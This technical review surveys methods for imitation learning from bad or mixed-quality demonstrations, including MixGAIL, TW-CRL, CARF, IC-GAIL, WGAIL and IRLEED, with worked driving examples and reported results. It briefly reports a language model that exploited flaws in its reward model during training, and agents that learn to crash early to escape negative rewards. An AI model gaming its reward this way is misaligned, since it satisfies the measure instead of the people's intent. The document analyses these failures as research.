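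The experiments on simulated control are consistent with this threshold. For each state, the reference policy proposed four actions, a learned value estimate ranked them, and the algorithm rejected the worst two. Learning from the rejected actions alone performed well on tasks that included making a humanoid stand, walk and run, but only with $\kappa$ above 1. Without the KL term, training could quickly collapse. Learning from accepted actions alone worked at every $\kappa$ tested, including zero. When both kinds had equal weight, the best results required $\kappa$ above 0.5.

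The label "negative-only" fits this test only loosely. The rejected actions were the worse half of the learner's own proposals, so rejecting them also identified the better half. The reference kept changing as the learner improved, whereas a fixed recording of a reckless driver gives much less guidance.

*Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a different kind of learner. A simulated point had to reach goals among obstacles, and the positive training relabelled each failed attempt as a success at reaching the place where it ended. The learner got stuck with positive feedback alone, improved slowly with negative feedback alone, and did best with both. The positive examples dominated early training, and the contribution of negative feedback grew as the policy improved. This comparison covers only one environment.

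Abdolmaleki and colleagues also ran a test on fixed data, 140,000 recorded episodes of a robot stacking objects. They trained a value estimate on all the episodes and used it to label actions in the first 40,000 as accepted or rejected. The KL term used all 140,000 and amounted to behavioural cloning, because the reference policy was available only as recordings.

| Training signal | Average reward |
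|---|---|
| Cloning all episodes | 24 |
| Accepted actions only | 27 |
| Cloning and accepted actions | 26 |
| Cloning and rejected actions | 77 |
| All three | 93 |

Cloning all the data copied the bad episodes, and there were too few accepted actions to learn from alone. Adding the rejected actions to cloning tripled the reward. The researchers acknowledge that they built the dataset to make this effect strong and that it may be weaker in more natural data. The labels came from a value estimate trained on the task's true reward, which an imitation learner doesn't have. With two recorded drivers, a policy cloned from the careful one would be the obvious reference, but it would bring cloning's tendency to drift into unfamiliar states.

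The language-model experiments used Gemma 2B, a small model from Google. For each of 500,000 prompts, the model wrote four answers and a reward model trained on human preferences ranked them. The best two became accepted examples and the worst two became rejected examples. Training only on rejected answers raised the model's reward as long as $\kappa$ was above 1. Training on accepted answers was stable at any $\kappa$, and training on both kinds was fastest.

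The version that used both kinds of answers learned faster, but it was also the quickest to exploit flaws in the reward model. Its answers at first beat the original model's in comparisons judged by GPT-4, but partway through training they began to do worse. A reference policy limits how far training moves the model, but it can't correct labels that mark the wrong answers as bad.

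## Where the negative demonstrations enter the training loop

A bad demonstrator's recordings can enter GAIL's training loop through the discriminator, the reward or the policy. The choice matters most for behavior that the good and reckless drivers share, such as stopping for pedestrians, because a method that pushes the car away from everything in the reckless driver's recordings also pushes it away from this behavior.

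### One discriminator for both demonstrators

GAIL's good demonstrations enter through the discriminator, so it is natural to put the bad ones there as well. Lee, Kim and colleagues, in *MixGAIL* (2020), tested this design as a comparison for their own method. They called it "gradient affecting" because the negative demonstrations change the discriminator's gradient. It subtracts one GAIL divergence from another, as in the objective with $\alpha$ above, but uses a single discriminator for both:

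$$\min_\pi\max_D\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[\log D]+\mathbb{E}_G[\log(1-D)]-\alpha\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log D]+\mathbb{E}_B[\log(1-D)]\big)-\lambda H(\pi).$$

(Their paper writes $\eta$ for $\alpha$.) Collecting the terms for one state-action pair gives

$$(1-\alpha)\,\rho_\pi\log D+(\rho_G-\alpha\rho_B)\log(1-D).$$

Neither logarithm is ever positive. In ordinary GAIL both coefficients are positive or zero, so the sum can't exceed zero and an optimal discriminator exists. But where $\alpha\rho_B$ exceeds $\rho_G$, the second coefficient is negative. As $D$ approaches 1, $\log(1-D)$ goes to minus infinity and its product with that coefficient goes to plus infinity, so the inner maximisation has no maximum (derived here). This happens because the two divergences share a discriminator. Subtracting a maximum is the same as adding a minimum, so the second divergence needs its own discriminator, which minimises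 the combined objective while the first maximises it.

On the two-state motorway, only the reckless driver accelerates when near the car in front, with an occupancy of 0.8. At $\alpha=0.5$ the coefficient on that pair is −0.4. Raising $D$ from 0.99 to 0.999999 increases the pair's contribution from 1.8 to 5.5, and it keeps growing without limit as $D$ approaches 1. The gradient on the network's raw output stays close to 0.4 throughout, whereas an ordinary classifier's updates shrink as it becomes more confident. Since the network uses the same weights for every pair, this growth can also distort its outputs for other pairs.

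If $\rho_G$ exceeds $\alpha\rho_B$ on every pair, the objective is ordinary GAIL with $\rho_G$ replaced by $(\rho_G-\alpha\rho_B)/(1-\alpha)$ (derived here). The reversed KL objective has the same target at small weights.

Lee and colleagues found that this version did not converge well when $\alpha$ started too high. They attribute the instability to pairs that appear in both sets of demonstrations, where the two gradients push in opposite directions. The formula suggests a different cause, because the objective grows without limit on pairs that the bad demonstrator visits and the good one doesn't. On a pair that both visit equally often, the gradients partly cancel and leave a positive coefficient of $(1-\alpha)\rho_G$, which is harmless for $\alpha$ below 1. Conflicting gradients may still add noise when the discriminator trains on small batches.

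### Failures in the learner's class

Changing which logarithm the bad data affects removes the problem. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning from Failed Experiences*, keep one discriminator and require it to classify failures as the learner's:

$$\mathbb{E}_B[\log D]>Z.$$

$Z$ is set to $\log\tfrac12$, so the geometric mean of $D$ on the failures must be above one half. A Lagrange multiplier, which is an adjustable weight, adds this constraint to GAIL's objective. The new term has an upper limit because $\log D$ can't exceed zero.

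If the multiplier is fixed at $\alpha$, the best discriminator is

$$D^*=\frac{\rho_\pi+\alpha\rho_B}{\rho_\pi+\alpha\rho_B+\rho_G},$$

as though the bad demonstrator's data had joined the learner's. The learner does best when this combined data resembles the good demonstrator's, so it compensates for the bad driver's excesses. At $\alpha=0.5$ in the three-pair example, ignoring dynamics, the learner brakes early 75% of the time, changes lanes 25% of the time and never closes up. Subtracting JS divergences at the same weight cut lane changes to 18%. This version also stays convex at every $\alpha$, because it is a maximum over functions that are linear in $\rho_\pi$ (all derived here).

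The weakness is that the reward is still $-\log D$, which can't fall below zero. A pair that only the bad demonstrator visits earns zero, the same as any pair that neither demonstrator visits. The car therefore learns that tailgating is unlike careful driving, but not that it is worse than other unfamiliar behaviour.

Zhu and colleagues ran small experiments on HalfCheetah and Hopper, using three random seeds and 30 expert trajectories, and kept up to 1,500 recent failed trajectories in memory. Their learning curves rise faster than GAIL's on both tasks. But many of the failed trajectories came from the learner itself, and GAIL already uses the learner's current behaviour as negative examples. Some of the gain may have come from keeping older mistakes in the discriminator's training data.

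### A separate discriminator for each

To penalise the bad demonstrator's behaviour below zero, a designer can train two discriminators. $D_G$ separates the learner from the good demonstrator, $D_B$ separates the learner from the bad one, and the policy receives

$$r(s,a)=-\log D_G(s,a)+\alpha\log D_B(s,a).$$

Each discriminator solves an ordinary classification problem with a finite answer. This is the correct training signal for the difference of two JS divergences.

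The table shows the reward for a pair, assuming that every demonstrator who visits it does so exactly as often as the learner. A discriminator then outputs one half if its demonstrator visits the pair, which contributes $\log2\approx0.69$, and 1 if not, which contributes 0.

| Demonstrators who visit the pair | Reward | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good only | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
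| Both | $0.69(1-\alpha)$ | 0.35 | 0 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad only | $-0.69\alpha$ | −0.35 | −0.69 | −1.04 |

The row for both demonstrators shows the overlap problem. Both drivers stop for pedestrians. At $\alpha=0.5$, the car earns half as much reward for stopping as for a habit that only the careful driver has, such as his route home. At $\alpha=1$, it earns no reward for stopping, the same as for driving into a field that neither driver visited. When $\alpha$ is above 1, it earns more for driving into the field than for stopping.

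Suppose a drive has 6,000 state-action pairs, and the two drivers differ only in the 30 where the reckless one runs a red light. At $\alpha=0.5$, the negative term deducts about 10 points of reward for running the red light and about 2,070 for harmless driving. The larger deduction matters because the alternatives do not all lose the same amount. Habits unique to the careful driver and unexplored states lose nothing.

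Islam proposes CHALIDE, which groups steps into learned strategies and looks for the points where a failure's strategy departs from the successful ones. It repels the learner from the failed trajectory only at those points, with weights that depend on time. In the driving example, it would not repel the learner from the 5,970 shared pairs.

### When crashing pays

The negative entries in the table create a second problem in tasks that can end early. A learner that drives recklessly at $\alpha=0.5$ receives a reward of −0.35 per step. With $\gamma=0.99$, another hundred steps reduce its return by about 22, whereas crashing immediately reduces it by at most 0.35, so reinforcement learning will favour crashing.

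Kostrikov and colleagues describe the same behaviour in AIRL, which has no bad demonstrator. Early in training, the discriminator easily tells the learner from the expert, so AIRL's rewards are mostly negative, and agents commonly learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert. A bad demonstrator makes this more likely when the learner initially resembles it.

Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy, a learned reward for an artificial state after the end of each episode, works here in one case, when only the reckless driver's recordings end early. The artificial state is then a bad-only state and keeps penalizing the learner after a crash. But if the careful driver's recordings also end, because he arrives home, both demonstrators visit that state. It is encoded with a single indicator and zeros for every other input, so a crash and a safe arrival have the same encoding. For $\alpha$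 below 1, the state then has a positive reward, which makes crashing even more attractive. A designer with a bad demonstrator would need different end states for different endings (this report's suggestion).

### MixGAIL's constraint reward

MixGAIL proper leaves the discriminator alone and adds the negative demonstrations to the policy's reward:

$$r(s,a)=-\log D(s,a)+\alpha\,C(s),\qquad C(s)=\frac{k(d_G)}{k(d_G)+k(d_B)},\qquad k(d)=\Big(1+\frac d\nu\Big)^{-\frac{\nu+1}{2}}.$$

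$C$ is the constraint reward. The distances $d_G$ and $d_B$ measure how far the current state is from the good and bad demonstrators' recorded states, and $\nu$ ($\alpha$ in the paper) sets how sharply the function $k$ falls with distance. $C$ lies between 0 and 1, and is above one half when the state is closer to the good set and below one half when it is closer to the bad set.

Lee and colleagues argue that this helps most at the start of training, when the discriminator is still inaccurate. If the car approaches its first corner too fast, the discriminator may not give a low reward because it has not yet been trained on the learner's cornering, but the recordings of crashes at corners lower $C$ immediately. States that both demonstrators visit should score near one half, so $C$ adds a roughly constant bonus there and does not disturb the discriminator. $C$ is also never negative, so it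 creates no incentive to crash early.

The constraint reward has a cost later in training. Ordinary GAIL is optimal when the learner matches the good demonstrator, but a fixed bonus for certain states moves the optimum elsewhere for as long as $\alpha$ is above zero. Lee and colleagues therefore reduce $\alpha$ during training in one of two ways:

1. Multiply $\alpha$ by a constant factor below 1 at each training step. They used this on a physical car.
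2. Multiply it by that factor only when the latest policy update raised the expected discriminator reward from the starting state by more than it raised the expected constraint reward. They used this in simulation.

They also estimate the two expected rewards with separate neural networks. A single network would have to relearn its predictions each time $\alpha$ changed.

### A distance to the average state

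The distance in the constraint reward is a root mean square over all $n$ recorded states of a demonstrator:

$$d_G(s)=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|s-s_i\|^2}.$$

Let $\mu_G$ be the mean of the recorded states and $V_G$ their average squared distance from it. Writing $s-s_i$ as $(s-\mu_G)+(\mu_G-s_i)$ and expanding the square, the cross terms sum to zero, because deviations from a mean always do. What remains is

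$$d_G(s)^2=\|s-\mu_G\|^2+V_G.$$

The distance therefore depends on $s$ only through how far $s$ is from the mean (derived here), so a state in the middle of the recordings counts as close even if the demonstrator never went there. The states where $C$ equals one half also form a plane, so the constraint reward can only separate good states from bad ones along a straight boundary.

Suppose the state consists only of speed. The careful driver spends half the time at 30 km/h in town and half at 110 km/h on the motorway, for a mean of 70. The reckless driver drives at 70 everywhere. The table gives the constraint reward with $\nu=1$. Its last column uses a per-state formula that replaces the two mean distances with a weighted average over individual recordings.

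| Speed (km/h) | MixGAIL's constraint reward | Per-state version |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| 70 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 110 | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| 150 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

MixGAIL's formula correctly gives 70 km/h a low score. But it also places the careful driver's own speeds closer to the reckless driver's, and it gives a high score to 150 km/h, a speed nobody drove.

The per-state version comes from Lee, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning with Mixed Qualities of Demonstrations for Autonomous Driving*. It gives each recorded state $s_i$ a label $l_i$ between 0 (bad) and 1 (good), and averages the labels with more weight on nearby states:

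$$C(s)=\frac{\sum_i l_i\,k(\|s-s_i\|)}{\sum_i k(\|s-s_i\|)}.$$

Neither formula uses the action, so braking and accelerating in the same state give the same constraint reward at that step. The car learns the difference only from the states that follow.

### MixGAIL on the track

Lee and colleagues tested MixGAIL in TORCS, a racing simulator, with nine random seeds. The car had to reach the finish line as fast as possible without hitting a wall. The expert was a trained reinforcement-learning policy, and the negative demonstrations came from a half-trained one that skidded and crashed. GAIL received 48,798 expert pairs. MixGAIL received about half as many expert pairs, plus 24,339 negative pairs. They report scores as fractions of the expert's score.

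| Method | Steps to 95% of expert | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 3.66 million | 0.995 | 0.989 |
| MixGAIL, decaying $\alpha$ | 2.65 million | 1.029 | 1.015 |
| MixGAIL, constant $\alpha$ | 3.38 million | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| Shared discriminator, decaying $\alpha$ | 2.78 million | 0.991 | 0.975 |

The negative demonstrations mainly made learning faster. Every method's final score was close to the expert's. The shared discriminator had the lowest final score but learned almost as fast as MixGAIL. Both fast methods reduced $\alpha$ during training, while MixGAIL with a constant $\alpha$ needed only 8% fewer steps than GAIL. On this task, reducing $\alpha$ seems to have mattered more for speed than whether the negative demonstrations entered through the discriminator or the reward.

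In a second test with five seeds, the researchers kept the total amount of data fixed and varied the share of negative demonstrations.

| Expert : negative | Steps to 95% of expert | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL, expert only | 3.40 million | 1.000 |
| 8 : 2 | 2.76 million | 0.993 |
| 7 : 3 | 2.75 million | 1.005 |
| 5 : 5 | 2.75 million | 1.023 |

One-fifth negative data gave nearly all of the gain in speed. The final score rose slightly with more.

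Lee and colleagues tested MixGAIL outside simulation on a radio-controlled car. The car steered using 20 laser range readings, and training started from a policy learned by behavioural cloning. The positive demonstrations came from human driving, and the negative ones came from a half-trained GAIL policy that hit the walls. Over four trials, MixGAIL finished at 0.969 of the expert's score and GAIL at 0.804. MixGAIL passed 95% of the expert's score after 72,816 steps, but GAIL never did. Lee and colleagues suggest that GAIL kept exploring unsafe regions that its demonstrations didn't cover.

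These experiments don't isolate the contribution of the negative data, because the constraint reward is also higher when the car is close to the expert's states, and the experiments didn't test a version with only that part. The 2021 follow-up gives some reason to doubt that contribution. It used a few labelled expert pairs and 48,000 unlabelled pairs, half of which came from the expert, and treated all the unlabelled pairs as negative when training MixGAIL. The table shows average scores over three seeds. The last column uses the per-state reward, with labels from a neural network that learned to reconstruct the expert's states and gave low labels to states it reconstructed poorly.

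| Labelled expert pairs | GAIL, labelled data only | MixGAIL | Per-state reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.263 | 0.049 | 0.055 |
| 300 | 0.370 | 0.598 | 0.605 |
| 600 | 0.637 | 0.586 | 0.795 |
| 1,200 | 0.768 | 0.886 | 0.871 |

With 1,200 labelled pairs, MixGAIL beat GAIL even though half of its "negative" data showed good driving. The distance formula may explain this. Mixing expert states into the negative set moves its mean halfway towards the expert mean, but the direction from the negative mean to the expert mean stays the same, so the constraint reward still points the right way (derived here). With 100 labelled pairs, MixGAIL failed almost completely. An expert lap contains about 2,400 pairs, so 100 give a poor estimate of the expert's average state.

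The mislabelling may have done more harm on the physical car, where Lee and colleagues report best scores of 0.679 for GAIL, 0.721 for MixGAIL and between 0.786 and 0.813 for three versions of the per-state reward. They say MixGAIL scored lower than the per-state reward because it treated good driving as bad.

*Safe CoR* (Kwon, Lee et al., 2024) reuses MixGAIL's formula, with a fast expert's demonstrations as the first set and a safe expert's as the second. It adds $0.1\,C$ to a known task reward and $0.01\,C$ to the measured safety cost, so resembling the fast expert raises the car's reward but also tightens its safety limit. In a driving simulator, the effect depended heavily on the learning algorithm, even at these small weights. Violations fell from 23.3 to 8.9 for one algorithm and from 16.0 to 13.7 for another, but for a third they barely changed and the success rate fell from 17% to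 2%.

### Blaming the end of a failed attempt

Another way to handle overlap is to assume that a failed attempt gets worse as it goes on. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TW-CRL*, study tasks with trap states, from which no action can lead to the goal. A robot enters one, for example, when it pushes an object off the table. The environment does not penalize entering such a state, so the learner may keep returning to it.

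TW-CRL trains a neural network to predict a reward for each state. A state at step $t$ of a successful trajectory gets the label $+w(t)$, and a state at step $t$ of a failed one gets $-w(t)$, where

$$w(t)=1-\left(1-\frac{e^{ct}-1}{e^{cT}-1}\right)^t.$$

$T$ is the length of the episode, and $c$ (written $\alpha$ in the paper) controls how late the weight rises. The weight estimates the probability that the learner has reached the goal or the trap by step $t$. It starts at 0 and ends at 1, so the first steps of a failed drive, which look like the first steps of any drive, get almost no weight.

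The network minimises squared error, so its prediction for a state tends towards the average of that state's labels. If successes and failures pass through a state equally often and equally late, the labels cancel and the reward is zero. But if nine failures pass through it for every success, the average is $-0.8\,w(t)$, even though the state may be a necessary step towards the goal (derived here). TW-CRL starts with successful demonstrations and collects failures from the learner's own attempts, so the ratio of failures to successes changes during training.

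The weights can also be much steeper than the idea suggests. For the mazes, Li and colleagues list $c=2$ and $T=300$, and with these values the printed formula exceeds one half only in the last four steps (calculated here). Unless their code rescales time, the labels would carry almost no information about the rest of the episode, although the method is meant to provide a dense reward.

TW-CRL nonetheless had the highest average return over five runs on seven of eight tasks, and effectively tied on the eighth. In the harder of two mazes with traps, it scored 201, compared with 114 for GAIL, the best alternative. In the easier maze, it scored 253, compared with 196 for the best alternative, and could find a shortcut that no demonstration had shown.

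Removing parts of the method gives better evidence about what the failures contribute. When Li and colleagues used only successes or only failures, learning was slower and final returns were slightly lower. Replacing the time weights with constant labels of +1 and −1 also hurt performance, and all these differences were larger in the harder maze. But TW-CRL uses information that GAIL doesn't, since something must label each new attempt as a success or a failure. On tasks without a clear goal, the researchers assigned these labels by applying a threshold to the environment's true reward. They also warn that the method suits tasks that progress towards an end, not repetitive ones like running, where a late step is no more important than an early one.

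### A limit on the policy's negative loss

Negative demonstrations can also act on the policy directly. If the policy learns by reducing its prediction error on good actions, a designer can add a term that increases its error on bad ones. This has the same flaw as the shared discriminator. The error on a bad action has no upper limit, so the policy can keep lowering its total loss by increasing that error.

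Zhao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CARF*, put a limit on this term for robots that learn from recorded successes and failures. Their policy uses flow matching, which turns random noise into a short sequence of actions by following a learned velocity. The repulsion term is

$$\max\big(0,\ c-L_{\text{bad}}\big),$$

where $L_{\text{bad}}$ is the squared velocity error on bad segments and $c$ is the current error on useful segments of failed attempts. Once the policy predicts the bad segments worse than the useful ones, the term is zero and the pushing stops. As training reduces $c$, this happens sooner.

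The method tells the segments apart with a separate network that estimates how far the task has progressed. This network learns from successful demonstrations and from copies of them with deliberately disturbed gripper movements. Segments of a failed attempt count as useful if they raise the estimate enough and as bad if they score below a second threshold, and training discards the rest. The robot can therefore imitate a well-aimed reach and avoid the fumbled grasp that follows it.

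The table gives success rates over 100 attempts per simulated task and 20 attempts at hanging a mug with a real robot.

| Training data | Lift a block | Put groceries away | Hang a mug (real) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 38% | 23% | 50% |
| Successes and all failures, imitated alike | 32% | 20% | 35% |
| Successes and useful segments | 39% | 21% | 70% |
| Successes and repulsion from bad segments | 43% | 26% | 60% |
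| All three | 48% | 28% | 85% |

Repulsion helped on all three tasks, and on the simulated ones it helped more than the useful segments did. However, the gains of three to ten percentage points from repulsion alone are uncertain. On the real robot, ten points represent two attempts. The repulsion term had a weight of 0.01, compared with 1 for imitating successes.

Other researchers leave the repulsive loss unbounded and give it a small weight. *ReWorld* (2026) pushes a driving policy away from trajectories that lie close to the expert's but score badly in simulation. Its repulsive loss has no lower bound by itself, and imitation counteracts it only while the repulsion is weak. Stronger repulsion made the car drive worse.

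### Multiplying out failed trajectories

In *Addressing Ambiguity in Imitation Learning through Product of Experts based Negative Feedback*, Bateman, Tyrrell and Zhu (2026) remove failures from the policy by multiplication. They address tasks in which all the demonstrations are good but show different solutions. If one person steers a robot arm over an obstacle and another steers it under, a simple learner averages the two and hits the obstacle.

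Their policy is a probability distribution over a space that they divide into small blocks, and they update it as follows:

1. Learn a distribution $\pi$ from the positive demonstrations and generate a trajectory from it.
2. If the trajectory fails, as judged by a person, learn a second distribution $\pi_B$ from that trajectory alone.
3. Replace $\pi$ with a new distribution proportional to $(U-m\,\pi_B)\,\pi$, where $U$ is a uniform distribution and $m$ is a mask of zeros and ones.
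4. Generate another trajectory and repeat until one succeeds.

Multiplying distributions in this way is called a product of experts. One factor close to zero is enough to rule out a region. The printed formula needs rescaling because $\pi_B$ concentrates on one path and can exceed $U$ there, which would make a probability negative.

Suppose a car's policy passes an obstacle on the left with probability 0.25, drives into it with probability 0.5 and passes on the right with probability 0.25. If a failure multiplies the probability of driving into it by 0.2 and leaves the other two alone, the probabilities after normalising are about (0.42, 0.17, 0.42). A second identical failure gives about (0.48, 0.04, 0.48), with left and right still in their original ratio.

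Every attempt, successful or not, starts in the same place and ends near the same goal, so multiplying out an entire failed trajectory would also remove the correct beginning and end. To prevent this, Bateman and colleagues set the mask $m$ to zero in any block that at least half of the demonstrations pass through, which protects the block from negative feedback. When no blocks were protected, the success rate dropped sharply because the feedback pushed trajectories out of known regions into unknown ones. Protecting blocks used by at least half of the demonstrations worked better overall than requiring three-quarters or ignoring the first and last sixth of each failure.

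In the simplest simulated task, with one demonstration above the obstacle and one below, the success rate rose from 0 to 60% after five rounds of feedback. On a harder slalom course with up to twenty demonstrated routes, it reached 50% after three rounds. Two of the successful runs there went through a central gap that no demonstration had used. In both tasks, the product of experts improved faster than either adding the failures to the training data with a negative weight or combining the distributions by a weighted sum.

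Bateman and colleagues also tested the method on a real robot arm that had to move a cube past a box, with one demonstration each for going left, right and over the top. They report a rise from 30% to 80% in one passage and from 10% to 100% after five rounds in another, with ten attempts per measurement. Both show a large improvement, but the discrepancy leaves its size unclear. The method needs a person to judge each attempt, and so far it has worked only on navigation tasks where a policy can be written as a distribution over paths.

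## Weighting several demonstrators

A fleet's recordings may come from fifty drivers, and a designer has to decide how much each one should count. These weights are easy to set if somebody already knows which drivers are good. Otherwise the learner has to estimate them, and most methods for doing so can ignore a bad driver's recordings but can't use them to learn what to avoid.

### One weight per driver

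Give each demonstrator $i$ a weight $w_i$, positive for a driver the car should copy and negative for one it should avoid, and minimise

$$f(\rho)=\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_i).$$

Let $W=\sum_i w_i$ be the total weight. Writing out the logarithms gives

$$f(\rho)=W\sum_x\rho(x)\log\rho(x)-\sum_x\rho(x)\sum_i w_i\log\rho_i(x).$$

The second sum is linear in $\rho$, so the sign of $W$ decides the shape of the problem. If $W>0$, the objective is strictly convex and, ignoring the environment's dynamics, its one minimum is

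$$\rho(x)\ \propto\ \prod_i\rho_i(x)^{w_i/W}$$

This result is derived here. Weights of 1 and $-\alpha$ give the two-source optimum found earlier, where the boundary at $\alpha=1$ corresponds to $W=0$. When $W<0$, training can again get stuck on a single behaviour.

In this example, two good drivers divide their time between braking early, changing lanes and closing up on the car in front in the proportions (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). Each has weight 1. A reckless driver, with proportions (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), has a negative weight. The table shows the learner's behaviour as the magnitude of that weight approaches 2, the good drivers' total.

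| Bad driver's weight | $W$ | Brake early | Change lanes | Close up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.447 | 0.447 | 0.105 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.564 | 0.391 | 0.045 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.745 | 0.248 | 0.007 |
| −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.964 | 0.036 | 0.00001 |
| −1.9 | 0.1 | almost 1 | 0.0000000009 | almost 0 |

The learner still stops changing lanes, even though the second good driver changes lanes twice as often as the reckless one. Near the limit, the learner keeps only the state-action pair with the largest value of $\rho_1\rho_2/\rho_B^2$. This ratio is 18 for braking early and 2 for changing lanes.

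The condition on $W$ is easy to break by accident. If a designer gives one careful driver a weight of 1 and each of three reckless drivers a weight of −0.4, the weights look safe but add up to −0.2.

The result also depends on whether the designer gives each driver a separate term or pools the recordings. With separate terms, a pair that any one good driver never visits makes the whole product zero. If one good driver always takes the ring road and another always drives through town, no policy has a finite KL divergence from both. Pooling their recordings makes the learner match the average of the two, which allows both roads. Pooling also helps with bad drivers. Suppose one reckless driver tailgates but never runs red lights, and another does the reverse. The tailgater's own negative term then gives the learner unlimited credit for running red lights. A pooled term doesn't, because the pooled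 recordings contain both habits. Separate terms make sense mainly when the designer trusts the drivers to different degrees.

### Confidence scores

Often nobody has sorted the demonstrators by quality. In *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) instead used confidence scores for a small part of the data. The score $c(x)$ is the probability that a state-action pair $x$ came from the good demonstrator. They argue that scores are easier to obtain than good demonstrations, since a basketball fan can judge a play without being able to make it.

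Let $p$ be the share of good data, so that the recordings as a whole have the occupancy $\rho_M=p\rho_G+(1-p)\rho_B$. By Bayes' rule, $\rho_G(x)=c(x)\rho_M(x)/p$. Their first method, two-step importance weighting imitation learning (2IWIL), trains a classifier to predict the missing scores and then runs GAIL with weighted demonstrations:

$$\min_\pi\max_D\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[\log D]+\mathbb{E}_M\Big[\frac{c}{p}\log(1-D)\Big].$$

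If the scores are correct probabilities, this is exactly GAIL on the good demonstrator's data. Bad pairs get weights near zero, so they have almost no effect on the learner.

Errors in the predicted scores carry over into the second step. The other method, IC-GAIL, doesn't predict scores. Its discriminator compares all the recordings with a blend of the learner's data and the bad data, $p\rho_\pi+(1-p)\rho_B$. The two distributions are equal only if $\rho_\pi=\rho_G$. The bad data in the blend doesn't repel the learner, because the recordings contain the same proportion of bad data.

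When $p$ is small, the learner makes up little of the blend and the discriminator hardly responds to it. Wu and colleagues therefore set the learner's share to at least 0.7. In their experiments $p$ was about a third, and with these values the optimum moves to $0.48\rho_G+0.52\rho_B$ (derived here), so more than half of it is bad behaviour.

The experiments used simulated robots, with equal amounts of data from an optimal policy and two half-trained ones. A classifier supplied scores for 20% of the pairs. 2IWIL and IC-GAIL both beat GAIL by a wide margin, and Wu and colleagues report that IC-GAIL came close to the optimal policy on four tasks. The optimum of IC-GAIL's objective can't explain that result, but the survival bias of GAIL's reward may have helped, since most of these robots have to stay upright. IC-GAIL learned more slowly than 2IWIL.

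### Weights without scores

Later methods tried to do without the scores. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Weight Imperfect Demonstrations*, computed a weight for each recorded pair from quantities that GAIL already has:

$$w(s,a)=\Big[\Big(\frac{1}{D(s,a)}-1\Big)\pi(a|s)\Big]^{\frac{1}{\beta+1}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the weights vary. A pair gets a high weight if the discriminator is sure that it came from a demonstrator and the learner is already likely to choose it. Their method, WGAIL, alternates between updating these weights and training the policy.

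The formula is derived from the idea that a pair's weight should grow with its advantage, which is how much better the action is than the demonstrators' average action in that state. The advantage is unknown, so the derivation replaces it with the logarithm of the demonstrators' action probability. This assumes that common actions are good. The paper's reason for expecting this to work is that good demonstrations resemble one another while mistakes differ.

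With half the data from an optimal policy, the WGAIL learner ran a distance of 182 on a four-legged robot called Ant, compared with 114 for GAIL. In a test with three sources, the average weights were 0.007, 0.141 and 0.587 from the worst source to the best, so the method ranked them correctly without labels. But it failed when 12.5% or less of the data was good. Reckless drivers who all tailgate in the same way would also violate the assumption, because their mistake is a regular pattern.

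Wang, Du and Xu (2023), in *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, treated every demonstration as unlabelled instead of estimating weights. Their method, UID, assumes that a share $u$ of the demonstrations resembles the learner's current behaviour. It subtracts that share from the demonstrators' side of the discriminator, leaving $\rho_M-u\rho_\pi$ on that side and $u\rho_\pi$ on the learner's side. Early in training the learner is poor, so the subtraction removes mostly poor demonstrations and the learner imitates the good ones.

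This advantage doesn't last, because the paper's theorem shows that training reaches equilibrium when $\rho_\pi=\rho_M$, where the learner copies the whole mixture, including the reckless drivers, just as GAIL would. UID can therefore only improve the path to equilibrium, or the policy the learner has when training stops. It still helped in practice. On Ant, WGAIL did best when half the data was good but fell to about GAIL's level when less than 25% was, while UID stayed above GAIL throughout. UID also did best of five methods on a robot assembly task where only three of the ten human demonstrations were good.

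### Estimating each driver's expertise

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) uses records of who produced each trajectory to estimate each demonstrator's bias and precision. Bias is the difference between the reward the demonstrator pursues and the true reward. Precision is how consistently the demonstrator chooses actions that score well on the reward they pursue. The method, IRLEED, estimates these together with one reward that all the demonstrators share. Each demonstrator influences the shared reward in proportion to their precision.

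Precision can't be negative, so the model can at most ignore the worst driver in the dataset. It wouldn't ignore a skilled reckless driver, because he is very consistent. It has to explain his driving through bias, and the data don't show whose reward is biased. IRLEED penalises large biases, and with two equally precise drivers such a penalty puts the shared reward halfway between theirs (derived here). With three reckless drivers and one careful one, the shared reward ends up closer to that of the reckless drivers. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the true reward is not the only solution and offer no guarantee of finding it.

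IRLEED suits demonstrators who have the same goal but fall short of it in different ways. On the video game Space Invaders, recordings of human players were almost useless alone, because their colours and timing differed from the simulator's. IRLEED scored 123 with the human recordings alone, 768 with a trained program's recordings alone, and 910 with both. Without the expertise estimates, the same learning algorithm scored 754 with the program's recordings alone and 755 with both.

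### A low score seen five times

None of these methods gives any recording a negative weight. In *PN-GAIL*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) returned to confidence scores and added a negative weight, motivated by what they saw as a fault in 2IWIL.

Liu and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions. At an amber light, for instance, the recordings might contain five cases of driving on, each with a confidence of 0.2, and one case of braking, with a confidence of 0.8. In 2IWIL's objective the five cases add up to $5\times0.2=1.0$, more than the 0.8 for braking, so the discriminator gives driving on the higher reward even though each case of it has low confidence. They conclude that 2IWIL inherits the preferences of imperfect demonstrators.

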